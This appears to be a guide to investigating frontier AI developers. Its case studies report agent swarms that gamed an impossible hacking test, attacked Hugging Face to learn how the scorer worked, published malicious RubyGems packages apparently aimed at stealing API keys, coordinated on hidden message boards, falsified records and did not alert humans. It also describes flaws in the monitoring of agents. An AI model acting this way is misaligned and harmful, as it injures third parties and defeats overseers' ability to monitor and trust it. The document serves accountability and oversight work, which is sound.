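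Court filings vary widely in value. A complaint contains one side's allegations, while a person who lies in a sworn declaration can be prosecuted, and an exhibit may be the company's own record. In California's complaint against OpenAI, the count of more than 80 losses of control deserves more weight than most of the allegations because it apparently comes from the company itself. Companies are also careful with investor filings, since investors can sue if misled, but a company may leave out a skipped safety test if it thinks investors wouldn't care.

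Investigators can sometimes use another organisation's records to check what a company's employees say. In 2025, xAI workers described child sexual abuse material on Grok. AIWI notes that xAI made no reports in 2024 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, while other companies made about 67,000 reports related to AI. The record of xAI's reports comes from outside the company and doesn't depend on the workers' memories, but it covers only 2024, and some of what the workers saw may have happened later.

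### The agents on the German wiki

The best example so far of an investigation from outside a developer started without a public disclosure from an insider. After the Hugging Face hack, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen looked for signs of other agents on the public internet, and published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September. Slade Byrd belongs to the nonprofit Nightingale Collective, and Kitts did the work as its contractor.

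*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how researchers began by guessing where such agents would leave traces. They asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of website an agent might manage to write to even if its developer meant it only to read. The answers included old forums and early wikis, and the researchers used a script to examine each category.

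This led them to DSE Wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, nearly all on that wiki. The agents had been answering timed research questions and were using the wiki's pages to share answers, since many had the same questions. A human administrator kept deleting the pages. On 19 June an agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name started with "ZZZ".

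To connect the agents to OpenAI, the researchers had to establish that the agents ran on OpenAI's models and that OpenAI, not a customer, was running them.

| Public evidence | What the researchers inferred | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Names such as "OpenAIResearcher" among more than 3,700 that the agents gave themselves | The agents ran on OpenAI's models | Anyone can choose such a name |
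| 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service | OpenAI, which relies heavily on Azure, hosted the agents | Azure has many other customers |
| Within minutes of an edit, ChatGPT's web-reading tool usually opened the same page | OpenAI's models were reading the posts | Customers' agents can use the tool too |
| Visitors from OpenAI's registered internet addresses arrived on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a brief return in July | OpenAI found its agents and stopped them | OpenAI found a customer's agents and cut them off |
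| Six weeks of activity at great scale, on tasks that match no public test | OpenAI was training or testing a model | A customer with a large budget had built a private test |

The web-reading tool is good evidence of which models were used, because OpenAI publishes the addresses the tool uses and the researchers counted 380,901 requests from them in June alone. An impostor could copy a name but would have had to send ChatGPT to the wiki hundreds of thousands of times. The evidence about who ran the agents is weaker. The visits from OpenAI's offices suggest that OpenAI did, but they could also have come from staff looking into a customer's misuse. Von Arx and colleagues answered this partly by arguing that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have stopped a customer's agents from trying some of what these agents tried, which is reasonable if the safeguards work.

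The researchers acknowledged that they had the agents' posts but not the reasoning the models wrote for themselves, which only OpenAI holds, and that they didn't know whether the task was training or testing. They published their data, including deleted pages they had reconstructed, so that others could check the analysis. They warned readers that the wiki publicly logs every visitor's internet address. An investigator who browses such a site can reveal an interest in it to the developer, but can avoid this by using a saved copy.

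The timeline published on 4 September referred to the visitors' addresses as "OpenAI-related IP addresses", but a later version calls them "OpenAI employee IP addresses". The public registry assigns 13 of the addresses to OpenAI, and the researchers attributed another 42 to employees because their behaviour was very similar. The earlier wording was better, because a registry identifies the organisation that holds an address, not the person using it.

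### What OpenAI confirmed about the wiki

OpenAI's first response confirmed nothing. It told TechCrunch that it hadn't been allowed to examine the findings before publication, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*. The next day it posted a statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. It referred to "the 'wiki incident,' where our agents wrote to several internet sites" and said it had considered the incident similar to misalignment it had already disclosed. (Misalignment here means a model behaving in ways its developer didn't intend.)

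In its statement, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, but didn't say when its staff found the wiki or whether they stopped the agents. Reuters asked what the company had known and why it had waited, but got no immediate answer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

Willison also quotes Reuters' accounts from inside sources. Two people said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four said some investigators had wanted to look more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI replied that claims its legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident" were false. Willison calls this denial quite narrow. It covers the lawyers and one incident, but not other staff or the wider inquiry. An investigator should ask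 about those separately and shouldn't treat their omission as an admission.

*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the office visits and other evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face hack. Somebody at OpenAI very probably did know, but it is less clear whether that person understood what they were looking at or told the people who wrote OpenAI's public reports.

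OpenAI and METR both published final reports on the Hugging Face hack on 26 August, and neither explicitly mentioned the wiki. But METR and Redwood Research were at OpenAI by agreement, and Redwood states that earlier incidents from training were outside the scope of their work. METR's omission therefore isn't evidence that it knew about the wiki and hid it, or that it had looked for other incidents and found none.

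### The RubyGems packages

Once the wiki findings were public, other people started searching. Volunteers in the group Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds were a handful of posts, and the volunteers usually couldn't tell who had run the agents. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a member of the group, made a much larger discovery on RubyGems, which distributes code packages for the Ruby programming language.

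In May, RubyGems received a flood of malicious packages, including more than 2,000 in two days, and suspended new registrations for four days. Security companies that studied the packages at the time could not understand why somebody had gone to great trouble to collect UK local government documents that were already public. The evidence was available for four months before anyone publicly connected it to OpenAI, probably because nobody outside the company had yet seen its agents behave like this elsewhere.

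Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) made that connection on 11 September in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They tested packages with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it rated them as entirely AI-generated. They noted that this was evidence of an agent swarm but not of OpenAI's involvement. But hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen gave "oai" as their author.

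An impostor could have chosen those names, but only before the wiki story broke. OSV's *MAL-2026-8208* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists one of the "oai" packages and dates from 7 July, two months before either investigation appeared. The researchers played no part in creating the entry, though it doesn't identify the package's author.

The overlap with the wiki is more persuasive. The RubyGems agents accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily. The May packages mostly fetched different files of a similar kind, so their link to the wiki agents depends more on shared methods. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as the researchers' report, also found the similarity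 to the wiki to be the most convincing clue, since OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

This time the researchers notified OpenAI, and the company confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". OpenAI said it had asked the agents to fill out spreadsheets and create reports, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*. Its confirmation left out the most serious allegation, that the agents had tried to steal users' API keys, the codes that let someone publish packages under another person's account. The researchers inferred the attempt from the packages themselves but couldn't tell whether it had worked. The RubyGems team found no evidence that anyone had stolen keys this way.

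| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents wrote to the wiki | Posts, addresses, web-reading tool | OpenAI confirmed it |
| OpenAI's staff found the wiki in June | Visits from its registered addresses | Well supported, not confirmed |
| OpenAI's agents used RubyGems | Package names, methods and files shared with the wiki agents | OpenAI confirmed it |
| The agents tried to steal API keys | Code in the packages | Inferred, not confirmed |
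| They succeeded | None found | Unknown |

The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible for the attack. Willison thinks OpenAI either still couldn't find the attack in its own logs or knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Both would be bad, but they are different failings, and the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is true.

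Later press coverage could easily mislead an investigator who counts sources. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* credits the researchers' report to RubyGems itself. Someone who read both the report and the article might think RubyGems had independently reached the same conclusion, when there was only one investigation.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, conducted a separate investigation. It searched its own sites for OpenAI's agents and confirmed that they had edited pages, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a public note-taking tool and generated heavy traffic, as Willison reported in October. A site's owner can see server logs that volunteers can't, so an investigator who finds a suspicious public trace should ask the owner to check them.

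OpenAI also widened its own review. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. On 25 September it said it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. OpenAI generally won't name these third parties, but they are free to come forward. Outsiders had found only some of the affected organisations and may still not know how many they missed.

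### Putting questions to the company

The investigator should write to the developer after saving the public evidence and testing the rival explanations, but before reaching a conclusion. Each question should cover one claim and ask for a record that could settle it. For example, "On which dates before 20 May did anyone run this test on the released model, and will you show us the record?" is much harder to answer vaguely than "Did you follow your safety policy?" To protect the source, the investigator can ask about every test promised in the policy, not only the one in question.

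In the letter, the investigator should also set a reasonable deadline and state what they expect to conclude if the company doesn't answer. This gives the company a reason to correct mistakes. OpenAI complained that it hadn't seen the wiki findings. That mattered little because the central claim was right, but the researchers couldn't be sure of that when they published.

### What a refusal shows

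A refusal to answer is usually weak evidence, because companies decline to discuss false allegations as well as true ones. Their lawyers may want silence during a lawsuit, the answer may contain a trade secret, or the press office may ignore small nonprofits. Suppose the investigator thinks the developer would stay silent 90 per cent of the time if the test was missing and 75 per cent of the time if it had run. Silence is then only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. It would raise the investigator's confidence in the claim from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent, no more than the colleague's second-hand story did.

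Silence is stronger evidence when answering would have been easy. If the developer readily gives dates for nine tests but won't discuss the tenth, the investigator might put the chance of that silence at only 40 per cent if the test had been run. The factor then rises to 2.25, and the probability of the claim rises from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. These numbers are again judgements, and three ignored letters about the same test still count as one refusal.

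Courts sometimes let a jury assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that destroyed or withheld it. They can do this because that party had a legal duty to keep the evidence or hand it over. A developer normally owes an outside investigator no such duty, so the investigator shouldn't assume that missing evidence would have hurt the developer. The report can still state what the investigator asked, when, and that the developer didn't answer. If the developer had a fair chance to produce the evidence, it can't reasonably object that the investigator reached a conclusion without it.

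### How the UN and the Worker Rights Consortium handle non-cooperation

UN fact-finding missions often investigate governments that won't let them in. The Human Rights Council set up a mission on Myanmar in 2017, but the government never let it into the country. The mission interviewed 875 victims and witnesses, some of whom it selected at random, and checked their accounts against satellite images, documents, photographs and videos. Random selection helps with independence because it prevents a single group from supplying all the witnesses. The mission also sent the government a list of questions and a draft of its 2018 report, but received no reply. It recorded the lack of cooperation and based its findings on the evidence it had gathered, using a standard of proof well short of certainty.

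The Worker Rights Consortium, an American organisation that monitors working conditions in factories making clothes with university logos, has a problem closer to that of an AI nonprofit because it investigates companies. It interviews workers away from the factory, usually without the managers' knowledge, so it can begin before the managers agree to cooperate. At Hansae Vietnam, a large supplier to Nike, the consortium couldn't get into the factory at first and published findings from off-site interviews in 2016. After pressure from universities and students, it inspected the factory later that year and published a much fuller report.

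The consortium can't compel a factory to let investigators in, but the universities that support it can. They license their logos to clothing brands and can require the brands to disclose where their factories are and to respect a labour code. A brand that obstructs an investigation may lose its licence. AI nonprofits have no comparable group of customers supporting them. Hospitals, banks and government departments that buy a developer's models could ask for a similar contract clause requiring the developer to answer an investigator's questions.

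## Investigating inside the developer by agreement

An investigator who cannot compel a developer or put commercial pressure on it can still ask for access. If the developer agrees, the investigator accepts limits on what to examine and publish. The investigator gets to see unpublished records, and the developer gets an account of its conduct that outsiders are more likely to believe than its own. The developer can end the arrangement or decline to repeat it, so it keeps some influence over the investigator even where the written terms give it none.

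An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer on such terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first embedded assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made an agent's activity much less likely to be monitored. Someone without inside access would have struggled to find this flaw, because doing so took detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

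### What the terms decide

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, with help from Redwood Research, is the fullest example so far of an incident investigation by agreement. The table draws on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Term | What the investigators and OpenAI agreed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved | No findings on OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes |
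| Dates | 26 June to 13 July 2026 | No study of earlier incidents in training, or of the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems |
| Records | Copies that OpenAI supplied, with a right to ask for more | The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves |
| Interviews | Nine researchers, at the investigators' request | Good information about the data, but no cross-section of staff |
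| Time | Two days on site, later six | Three people could read only a tiny part of the material |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 | No income depended on the findings |
| Tools | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to read the records | No access to the main model behind the attack, so no way to rerun it |
| Publication | The investigators wrote the report; OpenAI could remove non-public information | Readers depend on the investigators to say whether a removal mattered |

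Scope is probably the most important of these terms, because a narrow scope rarely looks like a refusal. If the developer refuses to provide a record, the investigator can report the refusal. A question left out of the agreement appears only in a list of exclusions, which most readers will skip. Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had proposed in July for incidents of this kind. OpenAI added the other, which asked whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a fair question, but its answer was also the most likely to help OpenAI.

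An investigator who has received a disclosure should turn the allegation into a question before signing an agreement with the developer. If an engineer has reported a skipped safety test, the agreement would need to cover which promised tests the developer ran and when, from the date of the promise until after the release. An agreement to study "the model's behaviour" would be useless for investigating that report.

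### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. OpenAI had planned a single visit but invited them back twice.

The investigators' main records were the messages the agents had sent one another and the agents' transcripts. A transcript records an agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote along the way.

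| Visit | Records available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries; then some 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Nothing with confidence, given the short time and doubts about how OpenAI had selected the data |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 transcripts | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
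| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set, making roughly 1,300 in all | The records covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board |

The investigators discovered the gap in the early transcripts by checking a random sample of 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. During the third visit, the investigators ran the check again and matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the transcripts, though a few of the matches were likely rather than certain.

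There is no sign that OpenAI had tried to hide anything. Its staff had assembled the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which is a sensible way to find the most dramatic material but can easily miss the rest. If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, the investigators would have described a complicated attack from less than a third of the evidence. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified some of the records.

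On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for getting more data, and added that they were happy to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI took that option because collecting everything would have needed much more time. The next draft stated that the transcripts covered a minority of the attack. Five days after receiving it, OpenAI invited the investigators back to examine a fuller set. METR presents this as generosity, and perhaps it was. It also suggests that the right to publish a list of limitations can partly substitute for a subpoena, at least with a developer that wants the report to be credible.

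Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text, often a short word). The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The bill was $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, so a small nonprofit probably couldn't repeat the work without free credits.

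The AI readers made mistakes and too readily believed the agents whose transcripts they read. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model was helping to investigate copies of itself. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its readers but wasn't confident that it would have caught any. It also pointed out that it couldn't have completed the investigation in the time available without them.

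### What the investigators found

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Tens of thousands of agents took part, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw.

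Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages they all used. One agent set up the main message board on the evening of 8 July. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators also concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas the usual account is that they wanted to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to compute the flags themselves. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have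 cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

The evidence for this motive is decent but not precise. An AI reader examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check those labels carefully. The scorer was probably the more common main motive, since the message board is full of schemes for fooling it, but the exact figures are too uncertain to rely on.

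The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one refused, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours beforehand joined in. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

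Around 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, though OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking for the test. The behaviour therefore wasn't confined to the experimental model.

### OpenAI's account of the same events

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It drew partly on the outside investigation, and the outside investigators worked from records that OpenAI had collected. Agreement between the two reports therefore shows that two groups interpreted the same data similarly, but it isn't independent confirmation. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

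OpenAI's own accounts of the hack cover topics that the investigators had agreed not to examine. In a talk earlier that month at Black Hat, a security conference, the company disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and had continued to break into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Charnock and colleagues also cite OpenAI's statements that the hack exposed gaps in its monitoring and that the company temporarily slowed model development afterwards. These admissions are believable because they are unflattering. But no outsider had tested OpenAI's explanation of why its safeguards failed or its assurances about the repairs, where the company had the most at stake.

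### The objection that OpenAI set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records and could remove non-public facts from the text. Charnock and colleagues are enthusiastic about this kind of work but regard the investigation as constrained, because the investigators couldn't query the main model or access the infrastructure data directly.

Developers can also influence a report more subtly. METR explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions. This is an unusually frank conflict-of-interest statement. No contract clause can remove the pressure it describes, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited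 back has a reason to be polite.

The agreement excluded the question of whether the hack belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents. The drawback of this narrow scope became clear on 4 September, nine days after publication, when outside researchers with no access revealed the thousands of posts on the German wiki. The August report did contain a clue in a footnote. Several OpenAI researchers had told the investigators that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. These staff were answering questions about one week in July but volunteered information about the months before it, which is a good argument for interviews even where the scope is narrow.

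In the report's defence, nobody without access could have found most of what it contains. Hugging Face's logs showed what the attackers did, but not the reasoning they wrote while doing it. The report also includes details a developer in full control would have been tempted to leave out, such as the participation of a publicly available model and the fact that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts missed most of the attack.

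Press summaries have overstated OpenAI's editorial role. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI itself changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report. According to METR, OpenAI gave feedback and the investigators made the changes. The investigators could have refused OpenAI's suggestions, but the two sides weren't negotiating as equals because OpenAI had power over non-public information.

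On balance, the investigation provides strong evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but almost none about whether OpenAI had managed the risk competently, because the agreement excluded that question.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised something similar. At the end of the month, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord, which commits them to independent evaluations. The accord has no clear instructions for conducting the reviews, according to RBC-Ukraine. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection for evaluators against reprisals by the companies.

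The details were left open, so the companies and the evaluators had to negotiate them. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial freedom for evaluators weeks earlier. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

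Both had accepted looser terms that spring. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Charnock and colleagues state that METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish. The companies' greater caution in October is understandable, because someone working in their offices learns far more than someone testing a model remotely. The two people told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators would pass secrets to rivals.

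Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to its own risk assessment teams' access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly.

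These terms are much better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, but so far only METR has them. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Only METR is in the top tier. An announcement that an "independent evaluator" has reviewed Anthropic could therefore mean very different things depending on the evaluator's tier.

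Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors regulators station in the largest American banks, UA.News reports. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners represent a government and the bank can't replace or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can presumably stop inviting it. Illinois's SB 315 will partly change this by requiring large frontier developers to undergo a yearly third-party audit of their compliance with the law, though they will still hire the auditor themselves.

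OpenAI also let outsiders back in to test its internal monitoring. Over three weeks, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results on 22 October. The test filled a gap left by the agreement of 29 July, which had excluded safeguards.

### Whether staff can approach the assessors

For anyone running a whistleblower channel, the most important term of the agreement is whether an engineer with a concern is allowed to approach the assessor first, though negotiators may treat it as a detail. An assessor working in the developer's building is easy to find, understands the technology and has access to the records, which makes the assessor one of the best people for an engineer to tell.

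Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors OpenAI named in November, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on a pre-approved list.

A list like this does more harm than its length suggests. Suppose four people know that a promised test never ran, and the list covers one in ten of the technical staff. If OpenAI had drawn the names at random, the chance of it including at least one of the four would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. Real lists aren't random and presumably favour people who work on the subjects under assessment, so a member of the safety team is more likely to be listed than the engineer who maintains the computing cluster and happened to see the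 job logs. The list is least likely to include the people most likely to know something that the assessors haven't thought to ask about.

OpenAI lets assessors ask to speak to people who aren't listed. This helps when an assessor already knows whom to ask for, but requesting one named engineer a week after that engineer was seen near the assessors' office suggests that the engineer has talked to them. It would be safer to ask for everyone who worked on a particular release and put the same questions to each.

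A weakness of Anthropic's more open policy is that it lets staff talk without promising them confidentiality. METR's staff use Anthropic's laptops and internal tools, so Anthropic may well be able to see who writes to them. The day before the agreement became public, METR called on developers to allow private interviews with staff, NDTV reports. It isn't clear whether Anthropic agreed. One measure discussed in the October talks, according to The Indian Express, was to have the developers' employees observe the assessors at work. That might protect trade secrets, but employees would be unlikely to report a manager's misconduct while a colleague was watching.

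Charnock and colleagues favour embedded assessment but seem undecided about informal conversations between assessors and employees. They observe that employees may tell on-site reviewers things they wouldn't put through formal channels, including concerns they haven't raised with management. They list this among the risks to the developer's intellectual property, which they suggest reducing by supervising the assessors and keeping them physically apart from unrelated work. Elsewhere they value direct contact with staff because it lets assessors compare the official account with what people experience. Both points are fair, but a developer that adopted every suggested precaution would lose much of that benefit.

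Assessors could settle much of this before they arrive. They can ask for a room where staff may talk unobserved, and a phone number or address that the developer doesn't control. They can also publish a short statement of how they will handle an employee's concern, including whether they must pass on the employee's name. Until they do, an employee should first ask whether the assessors must pass on names.

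### What an assessor can do with a serious concern

Suppose the cluster engineer does reach an assessor, who checks the job logs and finds no trace of the promised test. The assessor now has evidence that doesn't depend on the engineer. The next step depends on whether the agreement has an escalation procedure, and METR's public account of its March work at Anthropic describes none. Anthropic fixed one flaw within 24 hours of hearing about it, so any lack of a procedure did no obvious damage there. The response might be slower if an executive had approved skipping the test.

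Charnock and colleagues propose escalation in stages. The assessor would report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, who would be formally accountable for the developer's response. The assessor would take a serious or unresolved concern to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that also failed, and the case was particularly serious, the assessor would send a tailored and largely unredacted report to a government body. The agreement would specify in advance which government body to use and what would justify reporting to it.

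Their starting recommendations include only the internal stages. They treat escalation to government as a later priority, since developers may be less willing to volunteer for assessments that could end with a regulator. That is realistic, but it leaves the early agreements with no outside recipient when management and the board are both at fault. They also leave open what should trigger each stage, the point on which a developer and an assessor are most likely to disagree. And the procedure starts with the wrong person if the senior safety employee made the disputed decision. An agreement could solve that by letting the assessor skip anyone the concern implicates.

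Separately from this procedure, they want individual assessors to be able to act as whistleblowers. An assessor with a reasonably held concern about serious danger or wrongdoing should be able to report it to the relevant authorities, protected against retaliation by both the developer and the assessor's own organisation. Including the assessor's employer is shrewd, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has a similar motive to restrain an employee who wants to go to the attorney general.

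The agreement would need exceptions to its confidentiality terms for such reports. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that these exceptions expose developers to more liability and that it is hard to define which information an assessor could report. Without them, an assessor would have little protection. SB 53's safety-reporting protection almost certainly doesn't extend to someone employed by a nonprofit, and the federal trade-secret immunity wouldn't prevent the assessor from being fired.

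Assessors should also be careful about what they promise the engineer, because a court may be able to obtain their notes. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. It is safer to leave the engineer's name out of the notes, since the job logs can usually support the finding without it.

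## Receiving, checking and storing technical records

An outside investigator usually gets a copy of a job log from a source, while an assessor working inside the developer can read the log on the system that produced it. The investigator has to decide whether to take the copy, check whether it is genuine and decide how to store it. Someone could steal any copy the investigator keeps, or a court could order the investigator to hand it over, so it is often better to take a few well-chosen pages than a whole folder.

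### What to hold, view or refuse

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides a developer's records into four types. Structural records, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how the company intends to manage risk. Procedural records, such as evaluation methods, show how it designed its controls. Operational records, such as incident reports, show what staff do in practice. Technical records, such as logs and test results, show what the systems did. The four types are listed here roughly from least to most sensitive.

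They were writing for a company's own auditors, who need broad access. An outsider with one allegation can often prove it from less sensitive material. METR, for example, used only documents to review OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to have dangerous capabilities. The documents were enough to judge the method, but not the results. Written procedures also don't show whether staff follow them. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff had systematically failed to follow written procedures.

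| Record | What it can prove | Harm if it gets out | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | What the developer measured, and when | Usually modest | Hold the relevant pages |
| Transcripts | What a model did in one run | Private data, hidden reasoning, harmful instructions | Hold a short excerpt and view the rest in place |
| Logs | Whether and when something happened | Usernames and system details | Hold the relevant lines |
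| Code | How a test or safeguard works | Trade secrets, passwords | View in place |
| Architecture details | Whether a design makes a model harder to monitor | Large commercial loss | Take a description |
| Training data | What a model learned from | Private or illegal material | Take a description |
| Model weights | How the model behaves, for someone able to run it | Anyone could run the model without safeguards | Refuse |
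| Unfixed security flaws | That a system was vulnerable | Attackers could use them | Take a description, and make sure someone who can fix the flaw knows |
| Dangerous biological or cyber content | That a model gave this help | Could contribute to an attack | Refuse, and ask a qualified expert to describe it |

Viewing in place means reading a record on a device that somebody else controls and leaving with only notes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a version for parties that distrust each other, in which a representative of the inspected party watches how the inspector uses the computer. If the developer won't cooperate, the investigator can view the record at the office of the source's lawyer instead. The paper adds that model weights would typically need a computing cluster, so an investigator who refuses them loses very little.

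A developer that cooperates can still limit how much an outsider sees and for how long. OpenAI gave Apollo Research this kind of limited access to the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models when Apollo was testing them for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developer didn't intend.

### The procedure on receipt

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is a good model for handling the records an investigator accepts. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, produced it for people who use public online material to investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. Its advice on searching doesn't apply to files from a source, because they aren't public, but its rules on storing and checking files do.

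Under the protocol, investigators should collect material only if they can state a purpose for it, need it for that purpose, and keep the amount proportionate. An investigator who takes a whole folder may not know what is in it. The protocol also warns against collecting too little, because evidence can disappear. With a leaked record, the source's lawyer can keep the complete file while the investigator holds only the relevant part.

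**Investigators should ask for records in their original format.** A printout or screenshot loses most of the information about when and how someone made the file. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a lawsuit over MiDAS, the automated system that Michigan used for unemployment claims. The state agency proposed to go through the system screen by screen, print each page and scan the printouts, while defence lawyers argued that a single database query could export the same data. The court wanted to hear from technical staff on both sides before deciding whether the query would work, but it made clear that the agency couldn't use its control of the data to make the most burdensome method the starting point.

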